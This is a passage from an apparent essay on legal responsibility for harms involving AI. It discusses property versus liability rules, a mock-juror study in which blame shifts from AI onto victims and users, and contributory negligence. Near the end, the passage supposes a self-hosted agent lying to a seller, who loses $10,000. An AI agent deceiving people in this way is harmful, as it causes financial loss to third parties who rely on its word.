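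Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish two ways to protect a right. Under a property rule, no one can take the right without the holder's consent. Under a liability rule, anyone can take it without consent by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Amazon has been fighting for something like a property rule over its store. The camera seller has at best a liability rule against being misled, which protects him very little if he can't find the buyer.

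Advice to protect oneself can also turn into blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which scammers had cloned a voice from the victim's TikTok videos. Each juror judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

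In 97 of the judgments, people had put some blame on the AI. In 71 of these, at least some of that blame moved to the victim or the user, even though the company could have absorbed it all. For a self-hosted agent, blame that moves to the user usually reaches the right person, because the owner is both user and deployer. It is more worrying that the victim's share rose in 40 of the 97 judgments, although in many of these, people had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for this, the victim took on extra blame in 13 of 95. The experiment was small, and some of its cases gave the victim an obvious part in the accident, so real juries may blame victims less.

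Most American states reduce a victim's compensation by his share of the fault, but a few still use contributory negligence, under which any fault bars him from recovering anything. In those states, a seller who lost $10,000 to an agent's lie could get nothing if a jury thought he should have phoned the buyer first.
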